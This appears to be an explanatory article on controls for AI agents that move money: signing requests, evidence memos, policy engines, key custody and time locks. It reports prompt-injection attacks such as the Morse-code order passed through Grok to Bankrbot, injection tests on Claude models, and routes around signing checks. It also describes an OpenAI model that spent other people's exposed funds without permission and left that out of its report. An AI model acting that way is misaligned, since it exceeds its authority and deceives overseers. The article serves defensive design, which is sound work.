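# Controls on AI agents that move money: signing requests, evidence memos, policy engines, time locks and human approval

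## How an AI agent comes to move money, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through other programs. If one of those programs can make payments, the agent can spend or lose money.

One way to limit losses is never to give the agent the key to the funds. Instead, the agent submits each payment request with supporting evidence, and a program decides it using fixed rules. Some payments are delayed or sent to a person for approval. Only a person who provides a second proof of identity can loosen the rules. No single standard defines this design. Its parts come from banking, cryptocurrency custody, automated trading and access control, which had to deal with fast or untrustworthy payers long before language models existed.

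### From text to payment

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and fields to fill in. A payment tool might have fields for payee, amount and currency. When the model outputs a tool call, an ordinary program around the model reads the fields, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. So a payment starts as a short piece of text, which the model generates the same way as everything else it writes.

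That output can lead to a payment with very little in between. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started. An agent requests data from a web server, the server returns the code for "payment required" with machine-readable instructions, and the agent pays and sends the request again.

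Mao and colleagues reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for language-model software that keeps hold of assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions, and needs no human approval for each one. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, uses a different test: whether the software has the power to move assets under somebody else's authority. By that test, a simple script with a wallet may count, but a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create a financial obligation does not. Gong's test seems better for controls, because the possible loss depends on what the software can pay and hardly at all on how clever it is. The principal is the person or firm whose money the software handles.

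On a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in step, each ordinary account has a private key, which is a very large secret number used to release the account's money, and a matching public key that anyone may see. Wallet software combines the private key with the exact contents of a transaction to compute a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the transaction and that nobody altered it afterwards. For an ordinary account, the network checks the signature and the balance, but not who is asking or why. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, therefore describes the key as a bearer asset, meaning that anyone who has it can use it, as with cash. The access key to an ordinary web service carries less risk because the provider can restrict it to certain uses.

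A payment is final once nobody can undo it. Blockchains only add to the ledger, and reversing a finalised transfer would break the rules by which the computers agree, so the payer gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to send it. Bank payments vary. A cardholder can often dispute a charge, but a wire or an instant transfer usually becomes final quickly. After that, the payer's bank can do little more than ask the receiving bank for the money, which doesn't help if the payee has already emptied the account. Most of the useful controls therefore have to act before a payment is signed.

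### How much spending power agents have now

AI agents move less money than the publicity suggests, at least in shops. Stripe released a toolkit in November 2024 that lets agents issue and use virtual cards, and Mastercard and Visa announced their own agent products in April 2025. Yet *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the research firm Forrester said agentic payments did not exist. The products described that way were mostly shopping assistants that left a person to check out. According to PYMNTS's *The Intelligent Spend Shift*, Visa had counted hundreds of agent transactions by the 2025 holiday season, on a network that handles hundreds of billions of payments a year, and predicted that millions of consumers would have shopping agents by the 2026 season. In September 2026, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, still saw adoption in shopping but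 not yet in payments, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

Cryptocurrency is further along. Gong says this is because a program can control a blockchain address without a bank opening an account for it, so the technical means to experiment already exist. By October, PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) described agents' growing use of cryptocurrency to buy digital services as a sign of a practical market. The recorded sums are small. Mao and colleagues cite a figure of over $3 million for payments between agents on one platform, Virtuals, without escrow or verification, but warn that the figure is unaudited.

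PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Give CFOs Usage Pricing With Subscription Discipline* predicts that the first serious test inside companies will be in finance and procurement departments, where agents will pay for data checks and software by use, and that those departments will want spending limits. None of these figures measures how many agents hold a live wallet or card, so any judgment of how common the practice is rests on impressions.

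### Four causes of loss

An agent can lose money because it makes a mistake, is manipulated by prompt injection, pursues a goal its principal did not set, or runs on a machine that someone has taken over.

Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent, made the best-known mistake. Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, launched it in February 2026 with about $50,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL. A stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, roughly $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him its entire holding of 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, which had a market value of about $440,000. HodlFM reports that the recipient sold them all within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, probably because the market for the token was thin. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether it is measured by the quoted price or by what a seller could get.

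ChainCatcher reports two explanations of the error. An outside observer noticed that 4 SOL would have bought about 52,439 tokens, which is the amount sent with the decimal point three places out. In a post-mortem, Pash blamed a tool error that forced a restart, after which the agent recovered its personality from the logs but not its wallet state, and treated everything it owned as a small budget. Either way, the agent got a quantity wrong, and a program could have caught the error by comparing two numbers.

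Most mistakes are more ordinary. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) draws on 108 live blockchain operations by a deployed wallet agent. In one case, the agent swapped 200 USDT (a token that tracks the dollar) twice because a tool reported that the first swap had failed when it had succeeded.

Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The text could be in a news item, a token's name, a message from another agent or the small print of an invoice. In May 2026 an attacker used prompt injection on a pair of bots. Bankr, a trading service that takes orders in plain language, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so xAI's chatbot Grok had one. The attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass the result to Bankrbot. The decoded text was an order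 to transfer three billion DRB tokens, and Bankrbot executed it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) puts the loss at about $150,000, while Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* puts it at around $200,000.

A membership token in Grok's wallet had unlocked the larger transfers, though accounts differ on whether the attacker sent it there or found it there. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* adds that 80% of the money came back. More importantly for the design of controls, it reports that Bankr had once blocked commands that came from Grok's replies, but its developers did not carry the block over into the newest version of the agent.

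An AI agent can misuse money without any outsider's involvement, as happened in a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. On 26 June, an internal model was asked to update a crypto trading app and get its code to run on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. This required small fees in test tokens, but the model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, the model first failed to get free tokens, then wrote a script that checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases (words that unlock an account) were public. It found an address with enough tokens, used them to pay the fees, and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI noticed on 25 September, in an audit of old runs.

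*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the model's written reasoning, in which the model considered whether it had permission and settled the question on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The tokens had little real value, so the incident is evidence about behaviour, not losses. It also shows a limit of the whole design. Keeping the principal's key away from the agent would not have prevented this payment, because the agent found somebody else's key.

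The oldest of these problems is takeover of the machine. An attacker who controls the computer where the key is stored can copy the key and sign transactions himself, without having to manipulate the model. On 19 May 2026, Bankr said that an attacker had got into 14 of its wallets, and it promised to repay the losses. The cause was in dispute. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that the founder of the security firm SlowMist suspected manipulation of the agent, including prompt injection, while one victim saw no sign of a foreign login and suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. A limit on what the agent may request can stop a manipulated agent but not a thief who has the key, so the design puts the key in an isolated component, the signer.

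### Why a line in the prompt is a weak limit

The easiest control to add is an instruction telling the agent what it may not do. Pash announced on X that he had given Lobstar Wilde a vague instruction of this kind, to "make no mistakes". A more precise one would presumably have worked better, but it would have had the same weakness. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so a spending limit in the prompt is only one passage among many, and its effect depends on how the model weighs it against the rest.

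An AI agent can mishandle money even when no one is attacking it. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports on agents that traded with real money under the instruction "allocate up to 33%". The agents treated the 33% limit as a target, and some of them traded back towards it at every step.

Current models resist attacks fairly well, but not well enough to rely on. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes 20 test episodes, ten tasks each for Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model, with injections in six of the tasks. Both models ignored a fake invoice with the attacker's address on it, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service for moving assets between blockchains) that the attacker had planted in the documentation. An allowlist, a fixed list of permitted destinations kept outside the model, blocked the deposit. In a scripted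 version of the same attack, two setups that used a language model as the judge let the deposit through. Twenty episodes is a small sample, and the agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than they would be in real use.

The allowlist worked because its decision did not depend on the documentation. Such a check is deterministic, so the same request, rules and recorded state always produce the same decision, however persuasive the text the agent has read. *Holding Agents Accountable* makes the same point about both the Grok and the Lobstar Wilde transfers. Given a reliable record of the recipient and amount, a program can compare them with a list of payees or a cap without determining whether the agent was deceived or confused. However, the program can use only the information in its fields and records. A $4,900 payment to a known supplier for goods that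 never arrived will go through unless another part of the design catches it.

### A firm that lets an agent pay its suppliers

Suppose a firm's agent pays suppliers from an account of $200,000. The firm has set these rules:

| Payment or change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 to a known payee, within totals of $10,000 in any 24 hours and $40,000 in any 7 days | The agent may pay without a person |
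| Any other payment up to $25,000 | A person decides |
| First payment to a new payee, up to $25,000 | A person decides, and the payment waits 24 hours |
| Any payment above $25,000 | Refused |
| Loosening any rule | A person approves with a second factor, and the change waits 48 hours |

The daily and weekly limits apply to any 24 hours and any 7 days, so the agent cannot spend $10,000 just before midnight and another $10,000 just after. If it spends the full daily limit each day, it reaches the weekly limit after four days, having spent a fifth of the account. Mao and colleagues use a scale of autonomy from 0 (advice only) to 3 (a person sets only goals and constraints). This agent is at level 1 because it acts alone within strict limits and people approve the exceptions.

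A new packaging supplier sends an invoice for $4,200. The agent cannot pay it directly, so it submits a signing request that names the exact payee, amount and account, and attaches an evidence memo that explains the payment and cites the invoice and purchase order. The amount is small enough, but the payee is new, so the policy engine, the program that holds the rules, passes the request to a person. She checks the bank details against the supplier's contract and approves. The payment then waits 24 hours so that she or a colleague can still cancel it. After that, the signer produces the signature, the money moves, and the system stores the request, memo, approval and signature in a record that the agent cannot edit.

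Approving one payment to a supplier does not add the supplier to the list of known payees. Until someone adds it, next month's invoice will go to a person again. Adding the supplier would let the agent pay it without human approval. Because this loosens a rule, it requires a second factor and a 48-hour wait.

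## The signing request: asking for a signature without holding the key

Some weeks later, the packaging supplier is on the firm's list of known payees and sends an invoice for $4,000. Suppose the firm keeps its money in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, on Coinbase's blockchain, Base. The agent has no key, so it sends the policy engine a signing request like this one (long values shortened):

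```json
{
  "request_id": "packaging-co/INV-2291",
  "account":    "0x51c0...77ae",
  "payee":      "0x8f3b...d204",
  "asset":      "USDC",
  "amount":     "4000.00",
  "network":    "8453",
  "memo_ref":   "sha256:b61e...09c4",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-12T14:10:00Z",
  "payload": {
    "type":        "TransferWithAuthorization",
    "chainId":     "8453",
    "contract":    "0x3d7c...e81a",
    "from":        "0x51c0...77ae",
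    "to":          "0x8f3b...d204",
    "value":       "4000000000",
    "validAfter":  "1791813600",
    "validBefore": "1791814200",
    "nonce":       "0x2d90...61fe"
  }
}
```

The payload is the message the signer will sign, and it is the only part of the request that moves money. Everything above it is the agent's description of the payment. For a bank account, the payload would be the payment message to the bank, and the rest would look much the same.

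### What each field is for

This type of payload is an authorisation that anyone may submit to the USDC contract, the program on the blockchain that keeps the token's balances. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) says that the contract checks the signature, the payer, the payee, the amount, the time window and the nonce, a number that can be used only once. It has no access to the invoice or the firm's rules. The paper calls the difference between what the payer agreed to and what the signature enforces the "authority gap". Anything in this gap has to be checked before signing, because nobody will check it afterwards.

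The `account` and `payee` fields are addresses, which the rules can compare with a list. The `asset` field is a name, and anyone can create a token called USDC, so the rules should check the contract's address in the payload instead. The `network` field is Base's identifying number. The signed data also includes this number, so nobody can reuse a Base signature on another blockchain where the firm has the same address.

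*A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) recommends writing payment amounts as text, because computers store many decimal fractions inexactly. It also recommends fixing the number of decimal places for each currency, so that 150 and 150.00 count as the same payment. The document is one inventor's draft, submitted to the body that publishes internet standards, and it reports no tests, but its advice on formats is sensible. The USDC contract counts in millionths of a dollar, so $4,000 appears in the payload as 4,000,000,000. A mistake in this conversion could repeat the Lobstar Wilde error, in which the quantity was apparently wrong by a factor of a thousand.

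The `memo_ref` field is a fingerprint of the evidence memo, so nobody can swap the memo later without detection.

A signing request has two expiry times. The engine drops the request if it is still undecided at `expires_at`, and the token contract rejects the signature after `validBefore`. If the payment has to wait 24 hours, the second window must begin after the wait, or the signature will have expired by the time it is made. Das's sample authority lasts ten seconds, but windows are longer in practice. You et al. decoded 23,156 USDC authorisations on Base between May and November 2026. The median had 296 seconds left when it was used, and 0.6% had more than 30 days left. Whoever holds such a signature can't change the payee or amount, but can choose when to submit it.

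### From submitted to signed

| State | How the request gets there | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The engine stores the request and a fingerprint of its payload | Any state below |
| Waiting | A person has to decide, or a compulsory delay is running | Signed, refused, expired or cancelled |
| Signed | The rules pass, and any approval and delay are complete | The payment can go through until the signature expires |
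| Refused | A rule forbids it, a person declines it, or the payload does not match | Nothing |
| Expired | Nobody decides in time | Nothing |
| Cancelled | The agent or a person withdraws it before the signature | Nothing |

If the agent has spent $3,000 in the past 24 hours, the new payment brings the total to $7,000, and the request can go from submitted to signed in seconds. If it has already spent $7,000, the payment would bring the total to $11,000, above the daily limit of $10,000, so the request waits for a person. The agent can't edit a request in any state, so to correct one it files a new request, which goes through every check.

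If the agent receives the signature but doesn't use it, the $4,000 stays in the account, but the agent, or anyone who copies the signature, can still spend the money until the signature expires. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that spend on a person's behalf, handles this by setting the amount aside in the budget when the engine approves a request and counting it as spent when the signer returns the signature. The engine does not return the amount to the budget solely because the agent reports that it never sent the payment.

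For the same reason, an emergency stop works only on requests the signer has not yet signed. In Wang's protocol, a freeze rejects the agent's waiting requests and blocks new ones, but it doesn't recall signatures already released. The firm can cancel an unused USDC authorisation on the blockchain, but only if the cancellation is processed before the payment.

### Retries and replays

The request has an identifier because agents retry. If the payment goes out but the reply gets lost, the agent sees the same timeout it would see if the money hadn't moved. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ordinary hazards for agents that change live systems. A false report of failure also led a wallet agent to swap 200 USDT twice.

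The engine should therefore store the identifier with the payload's fingerprint and the result. If the same request arrives again, the engine returns the stored result. If the identifier is the same but the payload differs, it rejects the request.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one draft protocol without such a record could charge the payer twice if a reply was lost and the request was retried, because the software added the charge to the running total before it sent its reply. The proposed fix records the identifier, cost and result in one step. The finding comes from a mathematical model because the code studied did not yet include that feature.

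An identifier that the agent makes up anew for each attempt gives no protection against paying twice, since the second attempt looks like a new payment. Das makes the same point about the "idempotency keys" that payment companies accept from customers, noting that an attacker may change either the payment or the key while keeping the other. In the sample request, the identifier combines the supplier and the invoice number. The engine should build this identifier from the firm's own records, and accept a second request for the invoice only if the first ended without a signature or its signature expired unused.

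A smaller gap remains if the system pays first and records the payment second, because a crash in between leaves no record and the retry pays again. Das's remedy is to write "used, pending" before the payment and "posted" after it, and to make every retry read that entry first. A crash can then leave it unclear whether the payment went through, and somebody has to check, but a retry can't silently pay twice.

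On a blockchain, the nonce can serve as a second safeguard. The payer chooses the nonce, and the USDC contract checks only that it is unused, so the signer can compute the nonce from the request's identifier, payee, amount and memo reference. A retry then produces the same nonce even with a new expiry time, and the contract rejects the second payment if the signer mistakenly signs twice.

You et al. tested nonces of this kind for a related purpose, tying a payment to one order. On local copies of the deployed USDC code, a payment with a random nonce could pass as payment for a different order at the same price in all 300 trials, but in none when the nonce was computed from the terms. Sellers also need a record of their own. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, got 248 deliveries from a single payment in a live test of a seller that kept no such record.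 The seller bears that loss, and the payer's controls cannot prevent it.

### Why the signer has to read the payload

So far, the description and the payload have agreed. Suppose now that a manipulated agent, or a faulty tool, sends this:

| | Description | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Packaging supplier | Packaging supplier |
| Amount | $4,000.00 | 40,000,000,000 millionths, or $40,000 |
| Result under the firm's rules | Allowed | Refused, above $25,000 |

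A policy engine that checked only the description would allow the request, and the signer would release a fifth of the money in the firm's account. No later step would catch the error, because the token contract receives only the payload, which is valid.

Wang's signer instead decodes the payload itself and applies the rules to the actual payee, amount, token and type of operation, whatever the agent declared. The firm should also treat a mismatch as a reason to refuse, even if the payload passes the rules. For example, a payload for $4,500 is within the $5,000 limit, but if the memo gives reasons for paying $4,000, something has gone wrong.

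Reading the amount isn't enough if the signer misinterprets the type of payload. An "approval", a common blockchain instruction, lets another address take money from the account later. In tests by You and colleagues, an approval for the exact price still let that address send the money to a payee of its choice, after the deadline, in all 300 trials. An unlimited approval also let it take more than the price. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) makes the general point that the facts a signed object displays don't determine what it lets others do, and concludes that a safe object must constrain the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. The signer therefore needs a short list of payload types that it can fully interpret. Wang sends unreadable payloads to a person for review, but that person may not be able to read them either, so refusing them outright seems better for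 supplier payments.

For plain transfers, an even simpler option is to have the signer build the payload from the description, so the two can't differ. This is harder for trades, where an outside service often writes the payload and the effect depends on other programs. *Proof-Gated Signing* handles trades by simulating the transaction and checking how the balances change. It then wraps the real transaction in a check that undoes it if the result falls outside the proven bounds. This gives no guarantee about assets the method does not track.

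The same reasoning rules out signing an opaque hash. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes. Any change to the message changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the message from the fingerprint. Digital signatures are normally computed over this fingerprint, but a signer that receives only the fingerprint can't check whether it is authorizing a $4,000 payment or a transfer of the whole account. Wang's signer accepts only readable payloads and computes the fingerprint itself.

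### Changes between approval and signature

A hash that the signer computes from a payload it has read lets it detect changes made after approval. Suppose a person approves a $4,000 payment to the supplier, and the agent then replaces the payload before the signer acts. The engine has stored the hash of the exact approved payload with the approval, and the signer computes the hash again just before signing. If one digit of the amount or address has changed, the hashes differ and the signer refuses.

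*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes the same attack in a web browser, where a page rewrites a hidden field after the user has clicked "approve". At the moment of sending, its defence compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing message with those the user approved, and aborts if they differ. Any field left out of the comparison can still change. Das allows the designer to leave some fields out of the hash, such as a free-text remark to the payee, if the designer names them openly. If the whole payload is hashed, the designer doesn't have to decide which fields matter.

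A hash cannot detect a change outside the payload. While a request waits, the agent may use up the daily limit, or the firm may remove the supplier from its list. One remedy is to tie each request to a version of the rules. An Ethereum proposal for agents' wallets does this by including a hash of the policy in the data to be signed. However, refusing every request whose version is out of date would block many harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues point out that a routine update can change a record's version without changing anything the action depends on, and they favour checking the relevant facts again when the system writes the change. For the firm, that means running all the rules again immediately before signing.

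### No route around the policy engine

Wang states as a deployment assumption that every signing request must pass through the policy engine. If an attacker who controls the agent can call the signing functions directly, the guarantee is void. The protocol can't ensure this itself, so whoever installs it must. AESP's own evaluation is so far only a plan, with no results on how often the policy engine stops bad payments.

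The assumption also covers the stored rules and counters, which must be kept where the agent's software can't write to them. If the agent could edit the file that records its daily and weekly spending, it could reset the totals after every payment and empty the $200,000 account in 40 payments of $5,000, each within the rules. Wang wants this protection for the budget counters, the amounts set aside, the record of first payments and the freeze status. On a server, they could be kept in a file owned by a separate user account. In a browser, the ordinary local storage of the agent's own page doesn't qualify. The signer also requires the owner's signature for new rules, approvals and the lifting of a freeze, so the agent can ask for them but can't forge them.

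A careful design usually fails because there is an ordinary way around it, such as a backup of the key on a shared drive or a web console where a logged-in user can send money. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, describe an example in their own system. They built a guarded path through which an agent could have files signed, but developers' ordinary tools could access the same hardware directly. If both used the same key, an agent able to run shell commands could get its signature through the developers' tools and bypass the checks. They therefore require separate keys for people and agents. Das suggests listing every path that can produce the same payment and setting a date for closing each one that is still unguarded.

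A firm can also put some limits in the account itself, where they apply even after the signer has signed. Gong argues that a wallet that gives total control to whoever holds the key is a poor fit for agents, and wants spending caps and lists of payees as close to the wallet as possible. Under the Ethereum proposal, the account is a program on the blockchain that enforces a cap on each payment and, optionally, a daily cap. These caps would still apply if an agent got around the firm's policy engine. The proposal is only a draft, and an error in the program would put the money at risk, so the caps are better as a second barrier than as a replacement for the policy engine.

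### Where to keep the key

| Place | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process on the agent's machine | The agent's tools reading the key | An attacker with administrator rights |
| Hardware security module | Anyone copying the key, administrators included | Any request that arrives through a valid session |
| Secure enclave | Outside software reading the key or altering the rules | Errors in the code or rules inside it |
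| Key split between two parties | Theft of one share, or one party acting alone | A request that both parties accept |

A separate process is inexpensive and far better than leaving the key in a file that the agent can open, but it relies on the operating system to keep the agent and the key apart. A hardware security module is a device that creates the key internally and gives out only signatures, so nobody can copy the key from the computer's memory or disk. However, the module signs data without interpreting it. Sambrook and Sovio describe the agent's use of the module as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a component with authority carries out the requests of someone who has none.

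A 2026 architecture puts four layers of checks in front of the signing hardware. The agent must be registered, and it must open a short session with a quota of signatures. Fixed rules then check the permitted tools, the quota and the document's hash, and a language model judges whether the action fits the user's original request. The hash is the most important check because the operator commits to the exact document before the agent reads anything from outside. The signer then rejects any other document, even if the agent has been persuaded to request a signature for it.

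The tests used file signing, not payments. With the key held in a software imitation of a hardware module and the other layers switched off, injected instructions got the wrong document signed in 22.2% of 72 trials. Protecting the key therefore did not, on its own, prevent its misuse. Over all 144 trials, some of which tried to steal a key from an ordinary file, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without the architecture and never with it. The zero is less surprising than it looks, since a different document always has a different hash. The 18.1% isn't a rate for AI models in general, because it excludes a fourth model that resisted nearly every attack. In separate tests, all 80 direct attempts to replay, forge, alter or overuse a session failed.

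The results were weaker where the operator hadn't committed to anything in advance. When the attacker gave the substitute file a plausible name, the language-model judge didn't block it in any of 60 trials. The architecture refers such cases to a person, and it stopped every attack of that kind, but only because nobody answered and the request timed out, so the tests don't show whether a person would have noticed. Sambrook and Sovio suggest applying the idea to payments by committing the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. This would work for the packaging supplier if the firm's purchase order already fixes the price at $4,000, but not for an invoice that nobody expected.

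A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose code and memory other software on the machine can't read or change. It has an advantage over a plain hardware module because it can run the rules next to the key. Catena's *Binding Policy to Money* describes a product of this kind, built with the wallet company Turnkey. Catena claims that neither it nor the agent can move funds alone. Even if that is true, the enclave will still apply a bad rule.

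The last option splits the key into shares, and two parties compute each signature together without assembling the whole key. Alqithami links interest in such schemes to the key being a bearer asset. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) describes a wallet with two shares, neither of which the agent sees. Circle also warns that a compromised agent may expose credentials stored on its machine, which an attacker could use to start irreversible transfers. Circle says it can't tell whether a request with valid credentials came from the owner, and that its spending limits may fail, for example when several requests arrive at once. When a payment has no definite amount at the time the agent authorises it, Circle may only be able to notify the owner afterwards. These legal warnings don't measure how often such failures happen, but they show that splitting the key doesn't settle who may request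 a signature.

The firm could reasonably choose an enclave or a hardware module with the policy engine on a separate machine. The extra time hardly matters. Sambrook and Sovio measured about a third of a second for the fixed checks and a signature on a real security chip. The language-model judge added roughly another second.

### When the parts fail together

The agent, the policy engine and the signer are successive barriers only if they fail separately. To use invented figures, suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance each year of taking over the agent, and the same chance of taking over the policy engine. If the two events are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is 1 in 10,000. But if the engine runs on the agent's machine under the same login, taking over one means taking over the other, and the chance rises a hundredfold to 1 in 100.

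Circle's warning about stored credentials describes this kind of correlated failure. Two parties hold the shares, but if the agent's machine stores the secret used to request signatures from both, one break-in is enough to get a transaction signed. Wang's browser version runs the rules and the signer in an isolated worker on the same computer as the agent, so it depends on the browser and operating system to keep them apart. Sambrook and Sovio do not aim to defend against a compromised operating-system kernel, which could let an attacker send the hardware any input without learning the key.

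Shared data can cause the same problem without a break-in. If the agent is allowed to update the supplier database, and the policy engine takes its list of known payees from that database, an injected change of address will appear in both the request and the list, and the check will pass.

The firm should therefore run the policy engine and signer on a different machine from the agent, with different administrators and no shared passwords, and give the engine its own copy of the payee list. It also has to decide what happens when the engine goes down. Das's rule is that a timeout must never lead to a payment, so a fault in the engine will sometimes delay a supplier's payment. If the signer kept signing without the engine, an attacker would have a good reason to crash the engine.

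## The evidence memo: what the agent must show with each request

A payment can satisfy every rule about payees and amounts and still be for goods that never arrived. The evidence memo gives the firm a chance to notice this. The policy engine uses the memo to find records it can check, any person who has to approve or reject the request reads it, and an auditor can later use it to see why the firm paid.

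Each use of the memo requires different contents. The engine needs exact references to records, because it can't process prose reliably. The person needs a short explanation next to the records themselves. The auditor needs to know what the engine and the person were given at the time, even if somebody has corrected the records since.

For the $4,000 payment to the packaging supplier, the memo could look like this:

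```json
{
  "request_id": "packaging-co/INV-2291",
  "purpose": {
    "code": "supplier_invoice",
    "text": "2,000 shipping boxes, delivered in full."
  },
  "invoice": {
    "number": "INV-2291",
    "amount": "4000.00",
    "hash":   "sha256:7d02...e3f8"
  },
  "purchase_order":  "PO-1187",
  "delivery_record": "GR-0932",
  "instruction": {
    "ref":  "INSTR-14",
    "hash": "sha256:c9a4...10bb"
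  }
}
```

The signing request's `memo_ref` field contains the hash of this memo, and the memo repeats the request's identifier, so the agent can't reuse a memo that was accepted for another payment. The instruction, which the firm's purchasing manager signed with her own key when the firm added the supplier, is to pay this supplier's invoices against approved purchase orders.

Only the `text` field is free prose, and it should be short. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft standard for recording human approvals, lets an agent choose one of six reasons for involving a person, such as the payment's size or the lack of a precedent. The agent may add up to 280 characters, and the approver's software must not show anything longer. It must also build its description of the payment from the payment data, so the agent can't supply a misleading summary.

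### What a program can check

| Check | How the engine makes it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the instruction | Tests it against the purchasing manager's public key | Whether she understood what she signed |
| Invoice hash | Computes the hash of the invoice in the accounts mailbox | Whether the invoice is honest |
| Three-way match | Compares the order, the delivery and the invoice | Whether the warehouse counted correctly |
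| No earlier payment | Searches its own ledger for the invoice | Whether another invoice covers the same goods |

The three-way match, an old accounting control, compares the order, the warehouse's record of what arrived, and the invoice. Suppose the order is for 2,000 boxes at $2.00 each, the warehouse has recorded 2,000 boxes, and the invoice charges for 2,000 at the same price. The records support a payment of $4,000. If the warehouse had recorded only 1,800 boxes, they would support $3,600, and the policy engine would pass the request to a person because the invoice was $400 too high.

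The firm may want to ignore small differences so people don't spend time on rounding errors and freight charges. However, a 1% tolerance lets a dishonest supplier add $40 to every $4,000 invoice. At the agent's weekly limit of $40,000, this could cost about $400 a week without any request failing the match.

Searching for the invoice number isn't enough to prevent double payment. A supplier might send the same bill again as INV-2291A, by accident or on purpose, and the ledger would contain no payment under that number. The engine should also keep a running total for each order. Once the firm has paid for all 2,000 boxes on PO-1187, any further invoice against that order goes to a person, whatever its number.

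No program can establish from these records that the purpose is actually true. The firm may not have needed 2,000 boxes, or the warehouse may have signed for boxes that were the wrong size. A program also can't tell why the agent made the request. The agent might have paid this invoice ahead of others because of an instruction in its inbox, and the order, delivery and invoice would still match.

### Evidence from outside the agent's reach

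A matching hash doesn't prove that a document is genuine. If the agent can write to the folder where the engine looks for invoices, it can create a false invoice and put its hash in the memo. The check will pass because it only shows that the document is the one the agent meant. Similarly, an agent that can create both a purchase order and a delivery record can make a three-way match for goods that don't exist.

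The firm should therefore let the purchasing manager create orders, the warehouse record deliveries and the policy engine keep the payment ledger, and give the agent read-only access to all three. The engine should fetch each record itself, using the reference in the memo, and ignore any copy the agent sends.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a draft format for records of automated decisions, sets a strict test for independent evidence. The evidence needs its own valid signature. The reader must have obtained the matching public key from somewhere other than the record, and must know that the record's signer does not control the key's owner. Without that last condition, a signer could vouch for itself with a second key. Evidence that fails the test must not increase anyone's confidence in the decision, even if it carries a respected name.

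Farley also points out that a genuine signed statement can appear in many records, because nothing in it refers to a particular decision. The signature on GR-0932 proves that the warehouse recorded a delivery, but the agent could cite that delivery to justify two payments. The running total for each order also deals with this.

*Evidence Based Authorization*, an undated article that proposes a design without testing it, would extend the idea to the agent's whole working session. Ordinary software records the user's messages and every tool call in a store that the agent can read but not write to. The agent must cite an entry for each factual claim, and the system immediately refuses a request that contains a false citation. The system also checks where names and addresses came from. An address counts as evidence if the agent looked it up because the user said "send to Mark", but not if it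 only appeared in a retrieved document.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a related method in which each server derives in advance, from the user's task, a formula for the call it expects, and accepts the call only if its values fit. The values carry tamper-resistant records of their origin. In one example, the server rejects a transfer of 301 where the task implied 300, then rejects a transfer to the wrong recipient, and accepts the correct one. Like Sambrook and Sovio's advance commitment, this method can't help when the task leaves the amount to the agent's judgement.

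Records can be false even if the agent can't change them. Anyone can send a false invoice to the accounts mailbox, so the engine shouldn't rely on the invoice alone. If it also checks the order and delivery records, an attacker who can't alter those would have to invoice for goods that the firm had ordered and received but not yet paid for. Even then, the list of payees would stop the money from going to a new address without a person's approval.

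### Proof-carrying authorization

Computer science has a more formal version of the idea that the requester should supply the evidence. *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) proposed that a person asking a server for access should send a logical proof that the server's rules allow it. The method later became known as proof-carrying authorization, because it decides what someone may do rather than who they are. It adapts George Necula's proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

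Appel and Felten wanted a rule language that could express almost any policy. In such a language, no general procedure can find a proof for every true statement, so a server might search forever for a reason to grant a request. Checking a finished proof is easy, however, because the server only has to confirm that each step follows from a rule. They therefore required the requester to find the proof and send it to the server to check.

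Their main example has Alice asking to read a file called foo on Bob's server. Bob trusts a third party, Charlie, to say which key belongs to whom. He also knows Charlie's key and has a rule that Alice controls "read foo", where

A controls F means: if A says F, then F.

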